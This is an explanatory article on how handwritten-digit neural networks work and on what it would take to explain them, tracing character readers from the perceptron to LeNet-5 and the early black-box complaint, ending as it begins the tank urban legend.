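# Handwritten-digit neural networks and the gap between what networks do and how they do it

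## How a digit network works and what it would take to explain one

A handwritten-digit neural network is a program that takes a small picture of a digit and returns a label from 0 to 9. Such networks have read digits well since the late 1980s, and banks and post offices came to use them on cheques and addresses. They are also the usual first example in courses on machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. This way of making programs has led to an old complaint that the people who train a digit network often cannot say how it tells a 4 from a 9, even though they know exactly how they made it and can print every number inside it. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to explain how networks work from those numbers. Much of its effort now goes into far larger systems, such as the language models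 behind chatbots, but a digit network is small enough to examine in full.

Rules for recognizing handwritten digits are hard to write by hand. The chapter *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits* in Michael Nielsen's online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* gives the obvious rule for a 9, a loop at the top and a vertical stroke at the bottom right, and points out that anyone who tries to make it precise soon runs into many exceptions. Some people leave the loop open, slant the stroke, or curl it. A network can recognize digits without anyone stating the rule, so nobody has a stated rule to consult afterwards.

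### From pixels to an answer

The network in 3Blue1Brown's animated lesson *But what is a Neural Network?* has four layers of units. Each unit, or neuron, holds a number called its activation. The image is 28 pixels by 28, so the input layer has 784 units, each holding the value of one pixel. That value is 0 for background, 1 for the middle of a pen stroke, and something in between at the stroke's edge. Next come two layers of 16 units, a number chosen arbitrarily to fit on the screen, and then an output layer of 10 units, one for each digit. The network's answer is the digit whose output unit has the highest activation. The two middle layers are called "hidden" because they are neither input nor output, and the training examples contain no target values for them.

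Every unit after the input layer does the same small calculation. It multiplies each activation in the layer before it by a number that belongs to that one connection, the weight. It adds up the products, adds one more number, the bias, and puts the total through a fixed function:

$$a = \sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function, σ, turns very negative totals into numbers near 0 and very positive ones into numbers near 1. Newer networks mostly use a simpler function, ReLU, which replaces negative totals with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network needs a nonlinear function like these because without one, all its layers together would amount to a single weighted sum.

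It helps to do one unit by hand. Take an image of only 3 by 3 pixels and give a unit these weights:

$$\begin{matrix} -1 & +1 & -1 \\ -1 & +1 & -1 \\ -1 & +1 & -1 \end{matrix}$$

A vertical bar down the middle column covers the three positive weights, so the sum is 3. A horizontal bar across the middle row covers one positive weight and two negative ones, so the sum is −1. The negative weights distinguish the vertical bar from a solid black square, which scores 3 − 6 = −3 but would score 3, the same as the bar, if those weights were all 0. Adding a bias of −2 changes the totals for the two bars to 1 and −3, which the sigmoid turns into activations of about 0.73 and 0.05. This unit is therefore a crude detector for a vertical stroke, but only in the middle column. If the bar moves one column to the left, the sum drops from 3 to −3. Convolutional networks deal with this by applying the same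 few weights at every position.

Counting the full network's numbers is simple bookkeeping. Each of the 16 units in the first hidden layer has 784 weights and a bias, each unit in the second has 16 weights and a bias, and so does each of the ten output units:

$$(784 \times 16 + 16) + (16 \times 16 + 16) + (16 \times 10 + 10) = 12{,}560 + 272 + 170 = 13{,}002$$

About 97% of the network's 13,002 parameters are between the pixels and the first hidden layer. The parameters, the layout of the layers, and the choice of σ together determine the network's output for every possible image.

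### Where the numbers come from

A training procedure sets the 13,002 numbers automatically, using labelled examples. For digits, the standard collection is MNIST, a set of 70,000 scanned digits written by Census Bureau employees and high-school students. Researchers assembled it from two collections of the United States' National Institute of Standards and Technology. They usually use 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Different people wrote the digits in the two parts, so a network cannot get a good test score by learning particular people's handwriting.

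Training needs a measure of error. For each training image $x$ there is a desired output $y(x)$, which for a picture of a 6 has a 1 in the place for 6 and 0 in the other nine places. If $a(x)$ is what the network actually puts out, Nielsen takes the error over $n$ images to be

$$C = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_x \lVert y(x) - a(x)\rVert^2$$

Training uses the squared error because it changes smoothly with the weights, so its slope shows which way to move each one. The number of wrong answers is less useful because a tiny change to one weight usually leaves it unchanged. In gradient descent, the program starts from random numbers, computes the slope $\partial C/\partial w$ for every weight (how fast the error rises as that weight rises), and moves every weight a little way downhill, $w \rightarrow w - \eta\,\partial C/\partial w$. It updates the biases in the same way. The constant $\eta$, the learning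 rate, sets the size of the step. The program repeats these updates many thousands of times, in practice estimating the slopes from a small random batch of images each time. Nielsen's version takes 74 lines of code. With a single hidden layer of 30 units, it classified 95.42% of the test images correctly at its peak, in the best of three runs.

### Four answers to "how does it work?"

Asking how this network works could mean several different things, and much of the argument about "black boxes" comes from people answering different questions.

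One way to explain a digit network is to describe how it was trained. 3Blue1Brown's *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn* points out that the programmer never writes an algorithm for recognising digits, only one that adjusts the weights until the network does better on the examples. This explains where the network came from and helps an engineer decide what to try when training goes wrong. For example, Nielsen's network with 100 hidden units reaches 96.59% accuracy at a learning rate of 3.0, but only about 21% at 0.001 after the same thirty passes through the data, because the steps are too small to make much progress. But the same account would fit a network that sorts cats from dogs, so it doesn't explain how a digit network tells a 4 from a 9.

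Another answer is the full list of weights, which leaves nothing out. Someone with the list, a pencil and a table of the sigmoid could work out the network's output for any image in 12,960 multiplications, which would take about 36 hours at ten seconds each. They would then have the right answer but, most likely, no idea why it was, say, a 9. This is the central point of *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019). Lillicrap and Kording argue that the weights and elementary operations completely describe a trained network, and that students learn to understand the training code, yet nobody they know feels able to say how the network sorts its images.

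A recent experiment also illustrates how far a complete list of weights can be from an explanation. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of several small image networks as plain text, with no means of running them. The model got local arithmetic right. For instance, from the stored numbers of a network that Ahmed had stopped after three training steps, it inferred that training had lasted about three steps. It was much worse at identifying what the networks were for. It mistook a network that read Japanese characters for an MNIST digit reader, and one that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for a classifier of animal photographs. These are mostly single runs with one model, and a model with tools might do better.

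Explaining a network also requires saying what makes each hidden unit active and how its activity affects later layers. For the digit 0, Nielsen suggests that four hidden units might each respond to a different piece of the ring. If all four are active, the output unit for 0 should be active too. 3Blue1Brown's version adds a stage, with edges in the first hidden layer, loops and long lines in the second, and digits in the output layer. Both lessons present this only as a hope about what the layers might do. A later section examines whether the trained weights look anything like it.

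The last answer is an algorithm that a person could follow. The steps should be few enough to hold in mind, and each should make sense as a step towards recognising a digit, so carrying out 36 hours of sums would not be enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require a causal chain from input to output with no unexplained gaps. A list of roles can fall short of that, because someone could know what each of the 16 units in a layer responds to and still not know how the network decides when five of them point to a 4 and six to a 9.

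An explanation also has to describe the network's own algorithm, not just any algorithm for the task. One easily understood method is to average all the training images of each digit, then assign a new image to the digit whose average is closest. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, a note from the Alan Turing Institute, measured this method at 82.0% accuracy on the MNIST test images, against 96.7% for a trained network with two hidden layers of 32 units. On at least 1,470 of the 10,000 test images, the network is right and the averaging method is wrong, so the network is not simply using that method.

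Anyone who trains a network has its procedure and weights once training ends. People disagree about the roles of its parts and the algorithm it follows, and especially about whether a readable algorithm exists. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that one does for complex tasks. They observe that three rules are enough never to lose at tic-tac-toe, while no one has found a short set of rules for judging a position in the board game Go. A network that recognises images has also absorbed a great deal of detail from a world that may not compress either. They include even MNIST networks among those that people cannot readily compress into something readable. I would not rely heavily on this claim for digits, since they support it with only one citation, to an attempt to distil a network into a decision tree, and a failure to find a short description in 2019 is weak evidence that none exists.

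### Three tests of an explanation

An explanation based on strokes and loops is easy to make up and pleasant to believe, so it matters what evidence would count against it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that a person understands a network's decisions if knowing the mechanism lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical goal such as controlling it. The textbook definition in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes both prediction on new examples and testing by intervention. Building a working copy is a further and harder requirement.

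We can test an explanation of a digit network by using it to predict the network's answers on new inputs. Suppose one person thinks that a network recognises a 1 by its single upright stroke, and another thinks that it relies on the small amount of ink. Both explanations predict that the network will recognise an ordinary 1, so a useful test is a 1 drawn with a thick marker, with as much ink as an 8. The first explanation predicts that the network will still answer 1 and the second predicts that it will not, so running the network shows which prediction is right. (Ink alone is a poor guide to digits in general. Nielsen's classifier that uses only average darkness gets 22.25% of the test images right.) The prediction has to come from the explanation itself, because a copy of the network's weights would predict its answers perfectly without explaining them.

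A full pass is possible in at least one easy case. Goworek and colleagues had two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, translate the weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout into an ordinary program, without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. But this network was much tidier than a trained one, because Astra itself had written the weights earlier from a plan, and only 815 of the 20,486 were nonzero.

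An explanation of the network should predict what happens when a part changes. In Nielsen's example, four hidden units each detect a piece of a 0. If each feeds the output unit for 0 with weight 5, and that output unit has a bias of −17, then with all four fully active the total is 20 − 17 = 3 and the output is about 0.95. If one of the four is forced to zero, the total is −2 and the output falls to about 0.12. The account therefore predicts that switching off that hidden unit should make the network start missing 0s but hardly affect its recognition of 1s, which contain no piece of a ring. If the network still recognizes 0s as well, something is wrong with the account.

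Removing a unit from a digit network may have little effect on its behaviour because other units may do the same job. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists as an open difficulty how to tell whether the computation researchers have found is sufficient or only one of several that jointly produce the behaviour. Experiments in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) also found several different subnetworks that reproduced the same behaviour, and several different algorithms that matched the same network under the field's own causal criteria. An explanation can therefore pass a set of intervention tests that competing explanations also pass.

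**Construction by hand.** Lillicrap and Kording suggest that a really useful description of trained networks would let people write code that builds one directly, without training. This has worked, at least approximately, for one family of units in a large photograph-recognising network. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out from the weights how the network detects curves, then set the weights of an artificial version by hand. Its units responded to test curves much as the originals did.

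Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write out the weights of a digit network with two hidden layers of 32 units, in a single reply, without training the network or seeing the images. Each time, Astra designed roughly what the lessons describe, with a first layer that detects strokes, bars, loop interiors and patches of ink, and a second layer that matches these against several hand-drawn variants of each digit. Over three runs the networks averaged 49.6% accuracy, far above the 10% expected from guessing but far below the ten average images, and further still below the trained network. They did well on 0s and 1s (74–86%) and badly on 9s (17–23%), the digit with a loop at the top and a stroke at the bottom right. The experiment was part of a three-day sprint, and a patient person with access to the images might well do better. It also doesn't settle whether trained networks use strokes and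 loops, since Astra worked from a general idea of digits and not from any trained network's weights. It does show that the familiar account, when used as instructions for building a network, leaves out much of what makes a digit reader accurate.

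## Character readers from hand-built to learned features, 1958–1998

Early character readers usually had two parts. The first turned the image into a list of features, such as strokes and stroke ends, and the second weighed those features to identify the character. As LeCun, Bottou and colleagues explain in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998), designers usually built the first part by hand, spent most of their effort on it, and left only the second part to training. They could say what each feature was for because they had chosen it. Between 1958 and 1998, learned features replaced hand-built ones, and the readers became much more accurate. Designers could still explain why they had chosen a network's layout, but not why the numbers inside it had the values they did.

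### Fixed features and a trained decision

Oliver Selfridge's *Pandemonium* (1959) describes a recognizer as a hierarchy of "demons". Each computational demon tests the input for one property. Each possible answer has a cognitive demon that adds up the results using its own weights, and a decision demon picks the answer with the highest total. Selfridge proposed setting the weights by trial, keeping the changes that reduced errors. He also wanted to discard computational demons that contributed little and make new ones by altering or combining the useful ones. Training would then also have shaped the features somewhat, though the designer still had to supply the first set. His first application was telling dots from dashes in hand-keyed Morse code.

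The perceptron that Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958 used randomly chosen features. He and his colleagues built the Mark I Perceptron at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York. It had a 20-by-20 grid of photocells, and a plugboard connected these to 512 association units, usually in a pattern taken from a table of random numbers. An association unit switched on when its total input passed a threshold. Training changed only the weights from the association units to eight response units, using motors to turn the dials that set them.

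Rosenblatt's training rule comes with a guarantee. If any setting of the last layer's weights sorts all the training examples correctly, the rule finds one. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that for some tasks there is no such setting. Their argument is easiest to see with two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and a unit that should switch on when exactly one of them is 1. If the unit switches on when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ is above zero, it needs

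$$w_1 + b > 0, \qquad w_2 + b > 0, \qquad b \le 0, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + b \le 0$$

Adding the first two conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$, and adding the last two gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b \le 0$, so no weights satisfy all four. One association unit with input from both pixels would solve this small case. But Minsky and Papert showed that for larger images, at least one association unit needs input from every pixel to tell whether the number of dark pixels is odd. They also showed that to tell whether the ink forms a single connected piece, the units need input from more and more pixels as the image grows.

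Neither task is digit reading, for which another result in the same book is more encouraging. A weighted sum of units that each cover at most four pixels can compute the number of pieces of ink minus the number of holes. It equals the number of ink pixels, minus the number of side-by-side or stacked pairs of ink pixels, plus the number of solid 2-by-2 blocks. A 3-by-3 ring has eight pixels, eight pairs and no blocks, which gives 0, for one piece and one hole. An ordinary 1 gives 1, and an 8 with closed loops gives −1. Small fixed features can therefore detect loops, as long as the writer closes them and does not break the digit in two. The impossibility proofs assume features fixed in advance, and in 1969 there was no good general method for training features.

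Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron, published in English in 1980, learned its features without using labels. It alternates two kinds of layer. The S-cells each detect a small pattern, and all the S-cells in one plane have the same weights, so the plane detects its pattern anywhere in the image. Each C-cell responds if the pattern appears anywhere in a small neighbourhood, so the network tolerates small shifts. Fukushima modelled both on cells that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found in the visual cortex of cats. His training rule strengthened the connections of whichever cells responded most strongly to an image, so frequent patterns became features whether or not they helped to distinguish characters.

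### Forty-nine templates with a stated purpose

A group at AT&T Bell Laboratories in Holmdel, New Jersey, started again from features that people had designed. The group used zip code digits from real envelopes that had passed through the Buffalo post office. *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits*, a paper by Denker, Gardner and colleagues for a 1988 conference, described a long chain of hand-designed steps with a small trained network at the end.

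The program first scaled each digit to fit a rectangle of 20 by 32 pixels, sheared it upright, and thinned its strokes, to remove differences that do not affect which digit it is, such as the width of the pen. Then it slid 49 templates of 7 by 7 pixels over the image and recorded where each one matched. The designers chose templates for lines and line ends because biologists had found that the visual system is sensitive to them. One template, for example, detects the right-hand end of a roughly horizontal stroke. Its central pixels should be dark, and a horseshoe of pixels around them must be blank, a pattern that occurs essentially only where a stroke stops on the right.

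The program merged the 49 results into 18 by joining some with OR (either kind of right-hand end counts) and others with AND (several pieces together make an arc). It recorded each of the 18 on a coarse 3-by-5 grid, because only the rough position of a feature matters, such as a stroke ending near the top left. This gave 270 numbers for each digit, each of which can be described in plain words.

Training began only at this point. The group tried several classifiers, and a network with 40 hidden units did best, ahead of methods that compare a new digit with stored examples. Denker and colleagues explained in general terms that such units can combine the supplied features, all of which had names, into conjunctions and disjunctions. They did not list the combinations that their 40 units had learned, so even this largely hand-built reader had a part that nobody described.

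When the system had to classify every digit, it got about 6% wrong. It could also reject a digit, which suits a post office because a clerk can sort a rejected envelope, while a misread one goes to the wrong town. To bring errors down to 1% of accepted digits, it had to reject 14%. When the group gave the same classifiers raw 256-pixel images, with no thinning or templates, the error rates were at least five times higher. The group concluded that without careful engineering "a direct adaptive network attack would not succeed".

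### Training every layer

The same laboratory made the direct approach work within about a year, using backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams had popularized in 1986. Backpropagation calculates how the error changes with each weight in the last layer, then uses those results to do the same for the layer before, and so on back to the pixels. Hidden units can therefore be corrected without anyone deciding what they should detect.

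In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) dropped the thinning and the templates. Their network took greyscale images of 16 by 16 pixels and learned all of its 9,760 parameters from 7,291 handwritten digits. It misclassified 102 of 2,007 test digits, or 5.0%, and had to reject 12.1% to bring the error rate on the rest down to 1%. These results were only slightly better than the hand-built system's, but the designers had put in much less knowledge specific to digits.

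They had put in some, though, and a comparison in the same paper shows how much it helped. An ordinary network with 40 hidden units, each connected to every pixel, misread 8.1% of the test digits. It had 10,690 adjustable numbers, slightly more than the better network, so their number doesn't explain the difference. Most of the difference probably came from how the designers arranged the connections, although the better network also had more layers. The 8.1% is also surprisingly low. If using raw pixels had raised the 6% error rate fivefold, as it raised the error rate in 1988, networks without templates would have got about 30% wrong. Part of the gap may be because the later images kept their grey levels, while the earlier ones were pure black and white.

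A second paper from 1989 describes a smaller and more accurate network, which the group later called LeNet-1. Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, placed each 16-by-16 digit on a blank plane of 28 by 28, so that units near the edge would not run out of image. Each unit in the first hidden layer, H1, takes input from a patch of only 5 by 5 pixels. If $x_{r,c}$ is the pixel in row $r$ and column $c$, the activation of the unit whose patch starts there is

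$$a_{r,c} = f\Big(b + \sum_{i=0}^{4}\sum_{j=0}^{4} w_{i,j}\,x_{r+i,\,c+j}\Big)$$

where $f$ is an S-shaped function like the sigmoid. The 25 weights $w_{i,j}$ and the bias $b$ carry no $r$ or $c$, because they are the same at every position. The 25 weights are the kernel, sliding them over the image is a convolution, and the grid of results is a feature map. A 5-by-5 patch fits into 28 rows in 24 positions, so each map is 24 by 24. H1 has four maps, each with its own kernel.

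The group kept the patches small because people who work on shape recognition had long known that it helps to detect local features and then combine them. It shared the weights because a detector that is useful in one part of the image is likely to be useful elsewhere, and because a stroke end in a distorted digit may lie some way from its usual place. Sharing also reduces the number of weights and biases for the 2,304 units of H1 from 59,904 to 104. With fewer numbers to fit, a network is less likely to do well only on the digits it was trained on.

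The next layer, H2, averages each feature map over blocks of 2 by 2, which halves its height and width. If a stroke that activates a vertical-stroke detector in H1 moves one pixel to the right, the activity also moves one place to the right. Half the time it stays inside the same block, so the average does not change. The designers wanted this loss of detail because the later layers need only a feature's approximate position.

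H3 is another convolutional layer, with 12 maps of 8 by 8. A table in the paper lists which H2 maps feed each one, and eight of the 12 take input from two maps and the other four from only one. The table splits the network into two nearly independent halves, and the group gave no reason for the particular pairings. H4 averages again, down to 4 by 4, and all of its 192 units feed each of the ten outputs. The whole network has 4,635 units and 98,442 connections but only 2,578 free parameters. Counting one weight and one bias for each averaging map, the parameters divide up like this:

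| Layer | Size | What the designers fixed | Numbers that training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 4 maps, 24 × 24 | 5 × 5 patches, one kernel per map | 104 |
| H2 | 4 maps, 12 × 12 | averaging over 2 × 2 blocks | 8 |
| H3 | 12 maps, 8 × 8 | 5 × 5 patches on one or two H2 maps | 512 |
| H4 | 12 maps, 4 × 4 | averaging over 2 × 2 blocks | 24 |
| Output | 10 units | input from every H4 unit | 1,930 |
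| Total | | | 2,578 |

The group had a reason for nearly every entry in the third column, but it chose none of the values behind the numbers in the last column. It could explain why the network had a kernel and why the kernel was 5 by 5, but training set the kernel's 25 values over 30 passes through the data, which took about three days on a Sun workstation.

### The errors and the kernels

For this network the group added 2,549 printed digits to the handwritten training set and 700 to the test set. The network got 3.4% of the combined 2,707 test digits wrong. All of the mistakes were on handwritten digits, so the error rate on those alone was about 4.6%. To reach 1% errors on the handwritten digits, the network had to reject 9% of them. It accepted an answer only if the most active output was high enough, the second most active was low enough, and the gap between them was wide enough. The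 group chose these three thresholds using the test digits themselves, so the 9% is probably somewhat too low. Two people, Jane Bromley and Eduard Säckinger, read the same handwritten test digits by eye and got 2.5% wrong on average.

Le Cun and colleagues also sorted the network's mistakes by cause. The error rate of 3.4% meant about 92 mistakes. About half came from faulty segmentation, in which an earlier program had badly separated the digit from the rest of the zip code. Many 5s had lost their top stroke this way. Another quarter had the wrong label in the test set. Of the roughly 23 left, some were ambiguous even to people, and in a few cases the network was wrong "for no discernible reason".

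All of these causes lie in the images and labels. Someone who sees that a 5 arrived in two pieces can understand why almost any method would misread it, without knowing anything about this network. The images don't explain the few mistakes on clear digits, so the reason for those must lie in the network's 2,578 parameters. The group had all of these parameters but reported no attempt to trace such a mistake through them. They also didn't explain the network's correct answers, even for the several oddly drawn digits they printed that were quite unlike anything in the training set.

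The four H1 kernels contain 100 weights in total. The group printed one kernel between an input digit and the feature map it produces to show how the scanning works, but did not say what the kernel detects. In the paper on the larger network, LeCun and colleagues wrote one sentence about what the learned kernels detect, observing that some resembled known feature detectors in biological vision and in earlier character readers. Their examples were kernels that estimate a spatial derivative and kernels that compare the centre of a patch with its surround. A derivative kernel has positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other, so it responds where ink meets blank paper. A centre-surround kernel can pick out small gaps or spots.

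This is real but thin evidence about the roles of some units. It is striking that training produced detectors of a kind that designers had already been making by hand. But the sentence covers only "some" of the 12 first-layer kernels, with no count and no description of the others. Resemblance is also an easy standard to meet, because almost any kernel that is positive on one side and negative on the other will look like a derivative estimator. The group did not switch off a kernel to see which digits the network then recognized less accurately.

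The next layer is harder to interpret by eye. In the larger network, each of its units has 200 weights spread over eight of the first layer's maps. A positive weight means that the unit responds more strongly to whatever that map detects, so readers can't interpret the second layer's weights without knowing what the first-layer maps detect. General methods for interpreting hidden units were still at an early stage, and researchers returned to networks of this type with better tools much later.

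### Choosing weights to delete

The group did have one way of examining a trained network number by number, although its purpose was to make networks smaller. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, asked how much the training error would rise if they set one weight to zero and kept it there. They called this rise the weight's saliency. Deleting each weight in turn and measuring the error again would have taken far too long, so they estimated the rise from the slope and curvature of the error. For small changes $\delta u_i$ to the parameters $u_i$, the error $E$ changes by about

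$$\delta E \approx \sum_i g_i\,\delta u_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i h_{ii}\,\delta u_i^2 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} h_{ij}\,\delta u_i\,\delta u_j$$

where $g_i$ is the slope of the error for parameter $i$ and the $h$ terms are its second derivatives. Training has finished by this stage, so the slopes are close to zero and the first sum drops out. The last sum covers interactions between pairs of weights, and there are millions of pairs even in a network with 2,600 parameters, so they ignored it. They ignored all higher-order terms as well. Deleting weight $k$ means changing it by $-u_k$, which leaves

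$$s_k = \frac{h_{kk}\,u_k^2}{2}$$

Under this formula, deleting the smallest weights can do more damage than deleting larger ones. A weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 0.02 has a saliency of 0.0025. A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 2 has a saliency of 0.01, so deleting the smaller weight does four times as much damage. The group trained the network, computed the saliencies, deleted some of the weights with the lowest saliencies, trained again, and repeated.

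They tested this on the digit network with 2,578 parameters. Deleting by saliency raised the error much less than deleting by size, and random deletion raised it too much to plot on the same chart. The predicted rise in error matched the real one well until about 800 parameters (30%) were gone. After that the predictions were too low, partly because interactions between weights, such as two that do the same job, were no longer negligible. With retraining, they could delete about 1,500 parameters (60%) with almost no change in squared error on the training or test digits. Hassibi and Stork later kept the interaction terms in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1992) and reported that both Optimal Brain Damage and deletion by size often remove the wrong weights.

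Le Cun and colleagues also used the saliencies to redesign a network by hand. When they charted them for the earlier network, which had 9,760 parameters, they were surprised to find that several large groups of parameters were expendable. They removed the entire second-to-last layer, which had 30 units, roughly halving the number of parameters. The squared error rose tenfold on the training digits and by half on the test digits, yet the network misclassified fewer test digits. The layer had apparently served in large part to fit the training examples more closely than reading digits requires. Together with other changes, its removal led to the network with 2,578 parameters.

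Optimal Brain Damage is a useful check on what counts as explaining a network, because it predicts the effect of deleting a weight quite well without identifying what the weight did. A saliency of 0.01 means that deleting the weight is expected to raise the total error by 0.01, but it doesn't show whether the added error will be on 4s or 9s, or what pattern of ink the weight was helping to detect.

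### LeNet-5 and bank cheques

LeNet-5, which LeCun and colleagues described in 1998, follows the same plan on a larger scale. Its input is 32 by 32 pixels. Two convolutional layers with 6 and 16 feature maps alternate with averaging layers, followed by layers of 120 and 84 units and the ten outputs. It has 345,308 connections and 60,000 trainable parameters. The averaging layers now also have a trained scale and bias for each map, and depending on their values, a unit can blur its input or act more like an OR or an AND.

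The designers now explained the wiring table as well. Each of the 16 maps in the second convolutional layer takes input from a different selection of the six maps before it, usually three or four of them. This limits the number of connections, but its main purpose is to make the maps extract different features, which the designers described as "hopefully complementary". They could not know in advance what any of the maps would detect.

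In one layer they went further and drew the intended activations themselves. Each output unit has a fixed pattern of 84 values, all +1 or −1, which form a small picture of its character, 7 pixels wide and 12 high. The output is the squared distance between this pattern and the activations of the 84 units before it:

$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{84} (x_j - w_{ij})^2$$

The network chooses the character with the smallest distance. For an image of a 3, training therefore pushes the 84 units towards a small, neat picture of a 3. The designers did this mainly for reading text, where a capital O and a zero should have similar codes so that a later step can use the context to choose between them. They thought it was not particularly useful for single digits. It also lets anyone see what one inner layer represents by printing its activations as a picture. But the layer comes just before the answer, so the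 picture would show the network's likely answer but not how the network reached it.

To explain why exact positions do not matter, LeCun and colleagues described how one might recognize a 7 from the end of a roughly horizontal stroke at the upper left, a corner at the upper right, and the end of a roughly vertical stroke lower down. This is a clear algorithm that a person could follow, and a good argument for averaging. But they did not present it as a finding about LeNet-5, and they did not check whether the trained maps include a corner detector or whether the output for 7 depends on one.

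LeNet-5 misread 0.95% of the 10,000 MNIST test digits. When the authors added 540,000 randomly distorted copies of the training digits, the error fell to 0.8%, or 82 mistakes. Some of the 82 are ambiguous, but several are easy for people to read and are merely in a style that is rare in the training set. The authors ran many other methods on the same digits, and a selection shows how much of the accuracy depended on learned features:

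| Method | Where the knowledge about digits came from | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on pixels | training, one layer | 12% |
| Nearest stored image | the training images themselves | 5.0% |
| Network with 300 hidden units | training | 4.7% |
| The same network on straightened digits | a designed straightening step, then training | 1.6% |
| LeNet-1 | designed layout, then training | 1.7% |
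| Tangent distance | stored images and a designed list of distortions to ignore | 1.1% |
| LeNet-5 | designed layout, then training | 0.95% |

Human knowledge about digits still made a large difference. Straightening slanted digits before feeding them to the network cut its errors by about two-thirds, roughly as much as the designed layout of LeNet-1 did. Training shifted the designers' work from the features to the layout and the training images.

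The tangent distance method is especially relevant to whether a good digit reader has to be opaque. It finds the stored example closest to the new digit, ignoring small shifts, rotations, and changes of slant or stroke width. The method is easy to understand, and for any answer the program can display the stored digits that decided it. Its error was 1.1%, against 0.95% for LeNet-5, with a reported uncertainty of about 0.1% in the figures. In 1998, then, the best single network was only slightly more accurate than a method that can be described in a sentence. The stored-example method needs far more memory and computation, which is a serious drawback in a machine that reads cheques. It also does not explain LeNet-5, which works differently.

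"Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition" (1998) calls it "somewhat of a mystery" that ordinary networks with so many parameters do reasonably well on new digits. It also describes as theoretically puzzling the fact that training so rarely gets stuck in a bad solution. Both puzzles are about why the training procedure works, and neither concerns the feature maps. For practical purposes these were the important questions, because an engineer who wants a better reader can change the network's layout or the data without knowing what a given feature map responds to.

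NCR built LeNet-5 into its cheque-reading machines, which banks across the United States used from June 1996. Before LeNet-5 ran, one program found the fields on the cheque that might contain the amount, and another cut them into pieces that might be characters, mostly by hand-written rules. LeNet-5 then scored each piece as one of 95 printable characters or as rubbish. A hand-written grammar ruled out readings that were not valid sums of money, and a search picked the best of those left. "Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition" reports that the system read millions of cheques a day.

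Before automating, the banks required a machine to read half of the cheques with fewer than 1% errors and pass the rest to human operators. On 646 machine-printed business cheques, the new system read 82% correctly, got 1% wrong and rejected 17%, whereas its predecessor had rejected 31% at the same error rate. The new system decided what to reject by estimating the probability that its best reading of the amount was right. A bank could check that estimate against cheques its staff had read, without knowing what any of the kernels detected.

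## First attempts to read hidden units, and the black-box complaint, 1986–2005

While cheque readers were spreading, textbooks and research papers often claimed that nobody could know what the units inside a trained network did. The claim cannot be traced to a single origin. Versions that can be dated come from several fields and mean different things.

Alan Turing came close to the black-box complaint in 1950, when he wrote in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He was writing about learning machines in general and did not present this ignorance as a defect.

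Complaints about neural networks followed soon after backpropagation made hidden units trainable. Michael Mozer and Paul Smolensky joked in 1989 that a network is like a brain because anyone who opens it up sees only "a big pile of goo". They were introducing a method for estimating how much each unit mattered, so they evidently thought networks could be at least partly understood. In 1991 the psychologist Michael McCloskey objected to treating networks as theories of the mind. He argued that a network may make the same mistakes as people when it reads words aloud, but it explains nothing about reading until someone can say how it produces them. The neurophysiologist David Robinson went further in 1992 and called individual hidden units "largely uninterpretable". He thought the same might be true of many real neurons, which his colleagues recorded one at a time. The best-known attack on neural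 networks from this period, by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn in 1988, addressed a different question, whether networks can explain how people combine ideas according to rules.

Engineers who wanted to turn networks into readable rules stated the problem most bluntly. Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik wrote in 1996 that what networks learn is "usually incomprehensible to humans", and a year later José Benítez and colleagues published *Are Artificial Neural Networks Black Boxes?* These engineers knew the networks well, but they had some reason to stress the problem because they were offering a remedy.

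The most sweeping versions of the black-box complaint appeared in teaching material. Neil Fraser's web page *Neural Network Follies* (1998) described any trained network of more than a few dozen neurons as "virtually impossible to analyze and understand". Linda Null and Julia Lobur's 2003 textbook on computer organization put the limit at 10 to 20 neurons. Neither cited a failed attempt to analyse a network. Both drew the lesson from a story about tanks, and Gwern Branwen quotes both in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, his investigation of the story's origins.

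### The network that learned the weather

In the usual version of the story, the US Army wants a network that can spot tanks hidden among trees. Researchers photograph woods with and without tanks, train a network on half the pictures, and find that it sorts the other half perfectly. Then it fails on a new set. Someone notices that all the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and all the pictures of empty woods on sunny ones, so the network has learned to recognize the weather.

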